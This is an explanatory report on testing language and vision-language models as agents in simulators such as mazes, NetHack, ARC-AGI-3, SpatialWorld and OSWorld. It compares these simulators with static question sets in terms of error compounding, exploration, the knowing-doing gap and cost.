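# Evaluating language and vision-language models as agents in interactive simulators

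## How a model is tested in a simulator

A language model takes text as input and produces text. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds on fixed lists of questions with scored answers, where no answer affects the next question. Well-known examples are GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. But developers now also use these models to operate browsers, desktop computers, code repositories and robots, where each decision changes what comes next. To test that kind of use, evaluators connect the model to a simulator, a program that holds a state, updates it in response to the model's actions and returns observations. An observation is what the model receives about the state at one turn, as text, an image or both.

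### One question and one episode

A simulator tests a model in episodes, each a single run from a starting state to success, failure or a limit. In an exam, by contrast, the model answers a question, a grader compares the answer with a key, and the next question starts afresh. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing games into one benchmark and estimates that finishing an episode takes about ten turns in the simplest game and up to a hundred thousand in the longest.

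The same puzzle can be used for either kind of test. *MageBench* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used Sokoban, a game in which a character pushes boxes onto target squares. In the "Global" setting, the model received the starting position and had to produce all its moves at once. In the "Online" setting, it received new images as the game went on and could adjust its moves. By the definitions above, the Global setting is a question with a long answer, even though a game engine computes the score.

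Some tests of how a model acts are also question sets. Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, stores snapshots of pages and compares the model's next action with the one a person took (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*). A wrong click lowers the model's score but doesn't change the next snapshot.

### A few turns in a maze

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) prints the messages from a small text maze, which make the loop easy to follow. The mazes are six by six or seven by seven cells, and an episode allows nine moves. The state consists of the walls, the goal cell, the agent's current cell and the number of turns used. The route below is invented, but the simulator's responses are from the paper.

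The opening observation gives the agent's position, say (1, 1), and what lies in each direction: a wall above, a path below, a wall to the left and a path to the right. It does not give the goal's location. The prompt adds an instruction to reach the goal in the fewest turns and a format rule that the reply must contain up, down, left or right inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The model replies with some reasoning and a boxed "right". A short piece of code, the parser, extracts only that word, which becomes the action. No wall is in the way, so the simulator moves the agent to (2, 1) and returns an observation of its new surroundings.

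Suppose there is a wall above this cell too, and the model replies "up". The parser can read the reply, but the maze does not permit the move. The agent stays at (2, 1), and the model receives a message that it hit the wall, with a request for another direction. If the reply had contained no readable direction, the message would have been "Invalid action. Please try again." This report uses "invalid action" for both a reply that the software cannot read as an action and an action that the simulator does not allow in the current state. An unreadable reply still uses up one of the nine turns.

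On the third turn the model replies "right" and the agent reaches (3, 1), where the observation shows that down leads to the goal. The model replies "down", the simulator returns its congratulatory message, and the episode ends in success. If the agent had not reached the goal within nine turns, the episode would have ended at that limit. The recorded sequence of observations, replies and actions is called the trajectory.

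The opening message of this toy maze does not explain which way the coordinates run, so the agent has to infer it from its first moves. It cannot rely on a convention from other mazes, because they differ. In the maze prompt of *AgentGym* (2024), a suite of environments for language-model agents, a step to the right adds one to *y*, while in *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) a step east adds one to *x*.

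Evaluators also differ on when to end an episode. Einarsson allows at most 3*n*² moves in an *n* × *n* maze and ten visits to any one cell. Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, show models pictures of mazes with keys, doors and switches. They end an episode after three times as many actions as the shortest solution needs, or after 30 steps in a row without any change in position, inventory or mechanisms. In *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 17 visual environments, the agent can end the episode itself with a stop action, and the simulator then checks whether it has completed the task.

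### Agent, harness and protocol

A language model only turns an input into text, so it needs other software to act in a simulator. This software, called the harness (or scaffold by some authors), builds the prompt at every turn, keeps the history, supplies any tools and turns the reply into an action. The agent is the model together with its harness. Paglieri and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a model combined with a prompting strategy. A test result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a new harness can change the result even when the model stays the same.

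The protocol is the full set of fixed choices for running episodes: the prompt, observation format, action format, memory, limits and scoring. In the text maze, it includes the boxed answer, the nine-turn limit and a rule about memory. Chandra and colleagues run three episodes in each maze and, in most of the set-ups they compare, keep the conversation from one episode to the next, so a dead end found in the first episode is still in the conversation during the second.

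Evaluators use three more terms when they compare results. A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices so that anyone can reproduce a starting state. Einarsson used fixed seeds to generate five mazes of each size, so every model was tested on the same mazes. A held-out set consists of environments that the evaluator keeps from developers and models until the test. A human baseline is the result people achieved on the same tasks, which readers can compare with a model's score. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) keeps some environments private as a held-out set and, for a human baseline, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed.

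Evaluators must also define what counts as an action. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only inputs to the game, not reasoning steps or internal tool calls. The game is turn-based, so its state does not change however long the model takes to reply.

### The loop as a decision process

The standard description of the loop comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. It is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. "Partially observable" means that an observation may leave out part of the state. Li and colleagues write the process as ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, Ω, *O*, γ⟩, and each symbol corresponds to something in the maze.

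| Part | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, states | every situation the simulator can hold | walls, goal, current cell, turns used |
| *A*, actions | every move the agent can make | up, down, left, right |
| *P*(*s*′ \| *s*, *a*), transition rule | probability of next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s* | a certain move to the next cell, or none if there is a wall |
| Ω and *O*, observations | what the agent may receive, and the rule that selects it | position and the four neighbouring cells |
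| *R*(*s*, *a*), reward | a number for taking action *a* in state *s* | in the simplest scoring, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise |
| γ, discount | a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less | not needed, since episodes are short |

At turn *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ of everything it has received and done so far. It selects an action *a*ₜ using its policy π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), which assigns a probability to each available action given that history. The simulator draws the next state from *P* and the next observation from *O*, and the loop repeats. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ. Transitions can be less predictable than in the maze. In the slippery version of Frozen Lake, a small grid game, an agent that tries to step in one direction sometimes lands on a different neighbouring cell.

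The policy depends on the history because one observation can fit several states. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of text tasks for training and testing language models, shows this with two versions of a maze. In the fully observed version, every message gives the positions of the goal and the agent, as well as the adjacent walls, while in the partially observed version it gives only the walls. In one example of the partially observed version, the agent moves up and learns that there are walls to its right and left. That message would fit any cell in the middle of a vertical corridor, so the agent can work out which one it is in only from the record of its moves.

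A task can be partially observed even when the agent sees the whole scene. Guruprasad and colleagues give the agent an overhead view of the entire maze at every turn, but they describe the task as partially observed because the image doesn't show what a switch does, and the agent has to find out by using it.

In the textbook version of this process the policy outputs an element of *A* directly. A language model outputs text, so something has to bridge the gap. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, who test vision-language models in games with several players, write the bridge down explicitly as a function *M* that maps each text action to an action the game accepts. If *B* stands for the step that builds a prompt from the history, one turn of the agent reads:

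*x*ₜ = *B*(*h*ₜ),  *y*ₜ ~ model(*x*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = *M*(*y*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the reply. The simulator supplies the states, the transition rule and the observations, and the evaluator decides what earns a reward. The model only produces the reply from the prompt. *B* and *M* are the harness, which is ordinary hand-written code. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, *B* assembles the rules and available actions, the task, a request for reasoning, and an instruction about output format that allows *M* to parse the reply.

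With several players, each has its own observations, actions and rewards, and the next state depends on all their actions together.

### Where the simulators came from

Many of these simulators are older than the agents that evaluators now test in them. Reinforcement-learning researchers built them to train neural networks, often from scratch. MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies, dates from 2012, and the Arcade Learning Environment, which turned Atari games into test problems, dates from 2013. Gymnasium, originally called Gym, later provided a shared software interface so that the same training code could run in many environments. Wang and colleagues had to adapt Gymnasium to build VisGym on it. They replaced its standard actions, which are numbers or lists of numbers, with function calls such as "swap" or "rotate", and added written instructions and feedback.

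Text games made simulators better suited to language models. In TextWorld (2018), which has no pictures, the player explores rooms and handles everyday objects by typing commands. BabyAI (2018) puts an agent in a grid of rooms and gives it an instruction, such as to go to the blue ball and then pick up the grey key. ALFWorld (2020) pairs text versions of household tasks with a simulated three-dimensional home. The designers expected agents to be trained on these games, but once general-purpose language models could follow written instructions, they could attempt such games with the rules in the prompt and no training on the game itself.

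Testing language models as agents in simulators became common from about 2022. ReAct, a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published that year, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with each observation added to the prompt before the next step. WebShop, also from 2022, tests whether agents can find and buy products in a simulated online shop.

The benchmark suites of 2023 and 2024 collected many such tasks. AgentBench (2023) combined web browsing, games and databases. LMRL Gym included both mazes and conversational games such as Twenty Questions. WebArena (2023) provided working copies of several kinds of website, and OSWorld (2024) provided a similar environment for desktop computer tasks. BALROG ran older reinforcement-learning games through a common harness.

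The ARC benchmark series, which had been static since it began in 2019, became interactive in 2026. In the original puzzles, solvers had to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, described the upcoming *ARC-AGI-3* as the first major change of format since then. Other recent work uses simulators more to diagnose models than to rank them. Wang and colleagues separately vary the length of the history, the form of the observation and the feedback. Guruprasad and colleagues add or remove one maze mechanism while keeping the drawing style, actions and scoring fixed. In a newer type of simulator, a neural network replaces the programmed rules and predicts the next state. Li and colleagues describe systems in which a language model stands in for a web server and generates the page that follows a click.

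### The main families

Games are the oldest kind of simulator and still the most varied. NetHack, the hardest game in *BALROG*, is a dungeon adventure that takes people years to master. The agent receives a written description and a map made of keyboard characters, and replies with a game command.

Household and robot simulators place the agent in a model of a physical space. In ALFWorld, the agent chooses from a limited set of text commands to find and handle objects around a home. Simulators for robot control require much finer output that the agent cannot pick from a list, such as the exact displacement of an arm.

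Simulated websites and desktops reproduce the software that office workers use. WebArena's state includes everything stored on its sites, but the agent observes only the tab in focus or the part of the page that fits on the screen, so it has to remember what it found elsewhere.

The last family simulates customers and businesses. In τ-bench (2024), a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to resolve the customer's request by talking to the customer and calling the company's software tools. The customer's goal is part of the state, but it is in the instructions given to the model playing the customer, so the agent can learn it only by asking.

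## What a simulator shows that a question set does not, and when questions are enough

In τ-bench, an agent that never asks what the customer wants cannot help. A question set cannot show that failure, because the question writer chooses what information to include. Unlike a question set, a simulator can also show whether an early mistake makes later steps harder, whether a model acts on what it knows, and how many actions it wastes on the way to a goal. But simulators cost much more to run, and for some purposes a careful set of questions ranks models in nearly the same order.

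### Mistakes that carry over

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent would complete the task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but it would score 99% on a question set made of the same 100 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would score less than one point higher on the questions but complete the task about 90% of the time.

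Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If *p* is the accuracy per step, the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. For an even chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. They conclude that scores on short questions can seem to level off while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

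The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. In the text maze, however, an agent that takes a wrong turn can usually walk back. Suppose each mistake in the 100-step task sets the agent back one step and so adds two actions to the total. At the same accuracy as before, the success rate is still 37% if the episode allows exactly 100 actions, but it rises to 73% with a limit of 102 and to 99.9% with a limit of 110.

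Some simulators don't allow recovery from mistakes. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The same per-step accuracy can therefore mean near-certain success in a simulator that allows recovery and frequent failure in one that doesn't. Paglieri and colleagues included a version of Sokoban in their benchmark, and none of the models they tested solved any of the puzzles.

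Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, and then 37% is too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Suppose such a program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert was in. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never met, where the recordings are no guide, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Summing over every step at which the first mistake might happen gives a bound on the expected number of wrong steps that grows with ε*T*², where *T* is the number of steps in the task. If mistakes did not spread, the expected number would be only ε*T*. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is 0.2 wrong steps without spreading and up to 4 with it.

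This is a worst case, and an agent that can return to familiar situations will do much better. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the program over several episodes of interaction, so that it also learned from situations its own choices had led to. The same reasoning applies to tests. A question set made from recordings of people, such as Mind2Web, measures accuracy in situations that people reached, so it leaves out those that only the model's own mistakes would produce.

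Language models can also go wrong after a mistake because their earlier replies usually stay in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied a word at each turn and asked for the running total. The models had nothing to plan, and their answers did not affect which word came next. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

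To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models stayed more accurate over a long history of right answers, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

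Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this effect probably matters less than it did for the models of early 2025. But reasoning does not undo a change in the simulator. If a model mistakenly pushes a box into a corner, the box is still there even if the mistake doesn't affect the model's later choices.

### Information the agent has to look for

Someone writing a question about a kitchen picks a photograph that shows the relevant part of it, but an agent in a simulator may be facing the wrong way or be in another room.

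*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has 760 tasks in eight simulators, which cover homes, city streets and three-dimensional games. At each step the agent receives one first-person picture, with no map or depth measurements, and must move or turn to see more. The agent succeeds if the simulator ends in the required state. The best of 15 models, GPT-5, completed 17.4% of the tasks on average.

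The mean success rate was 50.2% on tasks that required the agent only to handle objects, such as switching on a device, but 4.2% when the agent also had to move around. GPT-5's rate fell from 69.4% to 12.1%. Difficulty with searching may explain the drop, but the combined tasks also tend to need more steps, which gives mistakes more chances to accumulate. Paglieri and colleagues also saw aimless searching in a much simpler setting, a text game in which the agent looks for a coin in a house. Models went back to rooms they had already searched and missed others completely.

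Sometimes the agent also has to discover the rules, as in the mazes with switches and the games of *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) distinguishes exploration, where a player takes actions to learn how a game works, from execution, where the player uses that knowledge to win. The older ARC puzzles have no exploration phase because the examples contain all the information the solver gets.

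Many models have taken both kinds of test, and ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, makes it possible to compare them.

| Model | Static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Interactive games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |

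Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 differ by about two points on the puzzles and 70 points on the games. Claude Opus 5 beats Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but scores less than half as high on the games. The static puzzle scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among these models for interactive work.

The comparison does not isolate exploration, because scores on the games also depend on how many actions an agent uses, and the games differ from the puzzles in other ways. Sonnet 5.5's result also appeared two months after Opus 5's, and Sonnet's developer may have trained it on similar games in that time. The two tests again give similar results for the best models, which score close to 100% on both.

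### Knowledge that goes unused

A model can answer a question correctly and then act as if it did not know the answer, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Paglieri and colleagues examined this gap in NetHack by asking seven models five questions about the game and comparing the answers with how the models had played.

When asked about rotten food, which can blind or kill the player's character, all seven models concluded, at least in part, that the player should avoid it. Five of them ate it anyway. The models were also asked about the stairs on the first level, which lead out of the dungeon and end the game immediately. Six models climbed them, but only two of those six, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, had concluded that this was a bad idea. The other four were wrong about the stairs, and a question set would have revealed that. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B are the clearest cases of models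 acting against their own answers, because they also ate the rotten food after warning against it.

Playing the game required more of the models than answering the questions did. A question about rotten food identifies the problem for the model, whereas during play the model has to notice it among everything else on the screen. The models were also from 2024, and the basic protocol had them name an action at each turn without reasoning first.

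Newer models still show a gap, though in a different form. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems could occur, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and the agent had to infer them from weekly figures. With each order, it also had to write down what it thought was happening. A second language model recorded which problems the agent had named in these notes.

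To judge the orders, Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's total cost with two computer programs on the same seeds. A simple program reordered up to a fixed level and ignored all signs of trouble. A much better one received the same weekly figures as the agent, calculated the probability of each hidden problem, and picked the cheapest response from a short list. The skill score is

skill = (*C*<sub>simple</sub> − *C*<sub>agent</sub>) / (*C*<sub>simple</sub> − *C*<sub>better</sub>)

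where *C* is the total cost. An agent that does no better than the simple program scores 0, and one that matches the better program scores 1. In one episode the simple program spent $9,101, the better one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Mean skill | Ran out of stock in weeks when it named the problem | Ran out in weeks when it missed the problem |
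|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models detected the problems about equally well, usually in the week they began. Yet two of them did worse on average than a program that detected none. If Deb and Krishnan had asked only what was wrong each week, the four models would have looked nearly the same.

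The models made opposite mistakes. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but it counted the delayed goods as incoming stock and ordered nothing more while its shelves were empty. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized that a canal had closed, but it bought so much protection that it was still paying for it long after the canal reopened.

The last two columns of the table show that every model ran out of stock more often when it had named the problem than when it had missed it. This is probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to survive, so the rate of stockouts after a correct diagnosis partly reflects how bad those weeks were. The skill scores are better evidence, but each model played each seed only once, and the better program knew the true probabilities of each problem, while the models had only a description in words.

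Some of the gap that *STOCKTAKE* measures may come from poor planning rather than from the model ignoring what it knows. A manager who knows that the port is congested still has to calculate how much to order, which is hard, whereas a NetHack player who knows that rotten food can kill needs no further knowledge to avoid eating it.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the gap inside the models. They had open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, play games with hidden information. The beliefs they decoded from a model's internal activity about what was hidden were considerably more accurate than the beliefs the model stated in words. Playing optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the result in about 95% of games. However, the internal beliefs were fragile, and writing beliefs into the prompt gave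 them more influence on the model's actions without reliably improving its results.

Giving a model more information does not necessarily help either. The research group Epoch AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the card game Earthborne Rangers. It gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map, let them play up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes. The models stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21 and showed very little sign of improving.

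### How much effort success takes

A simulator shows the sequence of actions an agent takes to reach a goal, which a question set does not. Two agents can reach the same goal with very different numbers of actions, and outside the simulator those actions may cost money or wear out a machine.

Counting actions also helps show when an agent has succeeded by brute force. In the 2025 trial of *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning agent was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it found out what it could click on. It completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions in total. ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the trial games were too easy to beat by random search, so counting only completed levels would have overstated how capable such agents were.

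Efficiency is hard to compare when agents succeed at different tasks. Gao and colleagues divide the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent used, and average this ratio over the tasks the agent completed. On physical tasks, GLM-4.6V completed 2.7% with an efficiency of 0.84, while GPT-5 completed 14.4% with an efficiency of 0.59. GLM-4.6V's higher efficiency doesn't show that it is the better agent, because a model that succeeds only at the shortest tasks has little opportunity to waste actions. The measure is more useful for models with similar success rates, such as Kimi-K2.5 (9.2% of tasks, efficiency 0.58) and GPT-5.4 (6.6%, efficiency 0.75).

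### The case for questions

Some researchers still argue that well-made questions can do much of what a simulator does. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, assembled 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 existing datasets, with 200 in each of five areas: web and phone screens, first-person video, robotics, games and spatial planning. A typical question shows a phone screen, gives the user's goal and the actions so far, and offers four possible next actions. Others cover what an agent would need to know before acting, such as which of two objects is nearer.

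The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 58.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The models also rank differently here than on general tests. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (questions about charts). These correlations come from a subset of the 22 models, and Gupta and colleagues do not say in the text how many.

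The most important comparison is with *SpatialWorld*, where agents have to act. For 12 models that took both tests, the correlation between the spatial planning questions and the physical tasks in the simulators was 0.895, which means a typical model moved by only one or two places between the two rankings. For finding out which models are best at this kind of task, 200 questions seem to give almost the same answer as hundreds of simulated episodes.

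Questions also put every model in the same situations, while in a simulator two agents soon end up in different places. An evaluator can also ask about situations that rarely come up in play. One of the NetHack questions was about using a wand of invisibility on a monster, and six of the seven models never got into a position where the answer mattered, so we can't tell from their play whether they would have used that knowledge.

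A question also makes it easier to see what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues sorted Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers by cause. On web and phone screens, 78% of its errors were failures to find the right button or field, and in games 71% were misreadings of the picture. Few errors came from misunderstanding the task. If agents fail mainly because they misread what they see, a test of single pictures will catch most of their errors.

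That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a question about one decision gives a model no chance to lose track of a long plan or fail as a result of its own earlier mistake. The count could not have included those failures. The analysis shows that perception is a serious weakness, but it cannot show how much of the failure in full episodes perception causes.

The correlation of 0.895 applies only to the pair of tests that match in subject, and the other four groups of questions agreed less well with the simulators. Because it is based on only 12 models, a standard approximation puts the true value between about 0.65 and 0.97. Many of the simulator scores are also close together. Three models scored 6.6%, 6.7% and 6.9% on the physical tasks, a spread of about two tasks out of 655, so chance could reorder them. Gupta and colleagues do not report how well MMMU-Pro would have predicted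 the *SpatialWorld* ranking of the same 12 models, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement is due to questions about acting and how much to the fact that stronger models tend to do better on everything.

Even a perfect correlation between question scores and task scores would predict only the order of the models, not the share of tasks each one completes. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the spatial planning questions correctly but completed 9.2% of the physical tasks.

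### Scoring one step at a time

Many *AgentVQA* questions come from single steps in recordings of people using phones and computers. Tests that score a model on recorded steps, as Mind2Web does, are called offline evaluations. In online evaluation, the simulator carries out the model's action and the evaluator judges what happens.

Offline scoring can mark a valid action wrong when more than one action would work. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a phone user who wants to delete an account with Lyft, a taxi service. The correct action in the answer key is to tap the Lyft icon on the screen. The user could also open the full list of apps and start Lyft from there. This takes one more step and works just as well, but it is scored as wrong because it doesn't match the key. In a simulator, both routes count as success because both end with the account deleted.

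They repaired or discarded such questions. Two language models first screened the candidates for ambiguity and other faults, which removed about 45% of them. Human reviewers then rejected about 60% of the rest as ambiguous, wrong or too easy, which left about 22% of the original candidates. The remaining questions have clear answers, but this filtering is most likely to remove situations with several good options, which are common in real work.

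An offline score can therefore be wrong in either direction. It is too low when the answer key rejects actions that would have worked, but it can overstate how well a model would complete whole tasks, because after every mistake the next question puts the model back on the path a competent person took. These errors do not reliably cancel out, so the same offline score can correspond to very different completion rates. For example, a model that matches the recorded action 90% of the time on ten-step tasks would complete about 35% of them if every mismatch made the task fail, but might complete nearly all of them if most mismatches were harmless alternatives.

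Online evaluation can also judge individual steps if the evaluator can tell whether a step helped. In a maze, a short program can calculate the distance to the goal before and after each move and give credit for any move that reduces it. Such a program is seldom available for a website, so evaluators usually check only the final state. If the agent failed, they have to read the trajectory to find out where.

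### What each kind of test costs

A multiple-choice question takes one call to the model, and a few lines of code can check the answer. An episode takes a call for every turn, and the prompts usually get longer as the history grows.

*SpatialWorld* limits each task to 2*g* + 10 actions, where *g* is the number of actions in a human annotator's solution. If the annotator needed ten actions, the agent may use 30, which means up to 30 model calls instead of the one needed to answer a question. The harness keeps the last 30 turns in the prompt. If each of those turns includes its picture, an agent that uses all 30 actions processes one picture on the first turn and 30 on the last, or 465 in total, compared with one for a single-image question. Providers often charge less for text and images that they have already processed, which makes the difference in price smaller but still large. Some *AgentVQA*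 questions also cost more, since its video questions can take 32 frames each.

Long games make testing more expensive. Paglieri and colleagues found that one example of a person playing NetHack could take more than 700,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers charge for, so they considered it infeasible to include such examples in the prompt. They also tested the reasoning model o1-preview on only one of their six games because of its price. Evaluators also have to install and maintain the simulators, and *SpatialWorld* needs eight.

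Writing a question set takes more work than running it. Since 22% of candidate questions survived, Gupta and colleagues must have started with about 4,500 to end up with 1,000, and people must have reviewed roughly 2,500 of the candidates by hand. But the team does this work only once, and everyone who uses the questions afterwards benefits. A developer who wants to compare 50 versions of a model during training can put 1,000 questions to each version. Running all 50 through hundreds of long episodes would be much harder to justify.

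### Choosing between them

Whether to use questions or a simulator depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Questions are enough to test a single judgement, such as whether a model can find the right button or knows that an action is dangerous, as long as everything the model needs fits in the prompt and the evaluator can define every acceptable answer. Questions are also better for testing situations so rare that an agent might not reach them in a hundred episodes.

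We need a simulator to support claims about whether an agent can finish a task, what it will cost, how it recovers from mistakes, or whether it will look for information it hasn't been given. Claims about conduct need one too, because a good result on a safety questionnaire shows that a model can recognize the right action, as the NetHack players often could, but not that it will take it.

Using both a question set and a simulator makes sense when there are many models to compare and only a few that matter. An evaluator can put the questions to all of them, then run the best ones in the simulator. This works only if the two tests agree, so the evaluator should first run a dozen or more models through both, on the same kind of task, and repeat the check when a new generation of models arrives. The check should include models with similar question scores, because Inkling 2 Small and Claude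 Sonnet 5.5 would have passed the same static screen, and the difference between them showed only in the games.

Simulators and questions can also be used together to explain failures. When an agent makes a fatal mistake, the evaluator can take the observation from that turn and ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the danger is. If the model can't identify it, it lacks the relevant knowledge or has misread the scene. If it can, the evaluator should check what else was in the prompt during play and whether the harness let the model reason before it acted.

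## Choosing or building the simulator

An evaluator can adopt an existing simulator or build a new one, and the options differ considerably. Paglieri and colleagues collected six older games in BALROG, *ARC-AGI-3* consists of 135 new puzzle games without instructions, and *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces office work on a desktop computer.

### Three designs

The six games in BALROG cover a wide range of difficulty. The turn counts below are rough orders of magnitude.

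| Game | What the agent does | Turns to finish | Time for a person to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | follows an instruction in a grid of rooms | 10 | seconds |
| TextWorld | explores a house and handles objects by text command | 100 | minutes |
| Crafter | gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive | 1,000 | hours |
| Baba Is AI | pushes word blocks that change the rules of the game | 100 | hours |
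| MiniHack | solves short tasks built from parts of NetHack | 100 | hours |
| NetHack | explores a dungeon full of monsters | 10,000 to 100,000 | years |

This range of difficulty keeps the benchmark useful for both weak and strong models. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed 78% of the BabyAI tasks and the smallest Llama model completed 8%. The best model in NetHack made only about 1.5% progress, so NetHack alone would have shown almost no difference between the models.

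In BALROG the agent starts with the rules and a list of actions. In *ARC-AGI-3* the prompt includes an instruction to win but no explanation of what winning means. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, and the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanisms of earlier ones. ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games. It started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but Unity was too slow, so it wrote its own engine to reach a target of 1,000 frames a second.

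*OSWORLD 2.0* is the successor to OSWorld, a 2024 desktop benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding the amounts in receipts, comparing them with bank records and looking up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim.

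The agent uses real desktop programs, but the 31 task websites, including an email service and a bank, are copies that the evaluator runs. Before an episode, set-up code loads each site's contents from a file, and afterwards the scoring code reads the final state. A browser cookie keeps each agent's data separate, so many agents can use the same site at once. Some tasks leave out information on purpose, and the agent can ask a simulated user for it. This user is a language model that answers only from facts the task's author supplied.

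| | BALROG | *ARC-AGI-3* | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of starting states | a program | game designers | trained annotators |
| Agent's starting information | rules and actions | an instruction to win | a user's request |
| When the state changes | after an action | after an action | in some tasks, also between actions |
| Public material | all six games | 25 of 135 games | all 108 tasks |

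### Realistic or abstract

A realistic simulator supports more direct conclusions about how well an agent does real work. A company that wants an agent to file expense reports will learn more from watching it file one than from its score on grid puzzles. But realistic simulators are hard to maintain.

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, describes what went wrong with the original OSWorld. The lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Other institutions still reported about 300 problems, which took a team of about ten people two months to fix. Some tasks used live websites, which changed their layout, blocked automated visitors or removed features. A speed-test site, for example, dropped the data export that one task required. Other tasks had correct solutions that the lab had not considered. One task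 involved joining two tables but didn't specify what to do with the header rows, so the scoring code had to accept every reasonable version.

Repairs and live data also make old and new scores harder to compare. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks relied on live data, and that the maintainers had changed about 10% of the task instructions since the benchmark's major repair.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks and found that 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the scoring code rejected the result, and in seven the task was impossible. Five of those seven cases came from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, where agents met broken search engines and tests meant to block bots.

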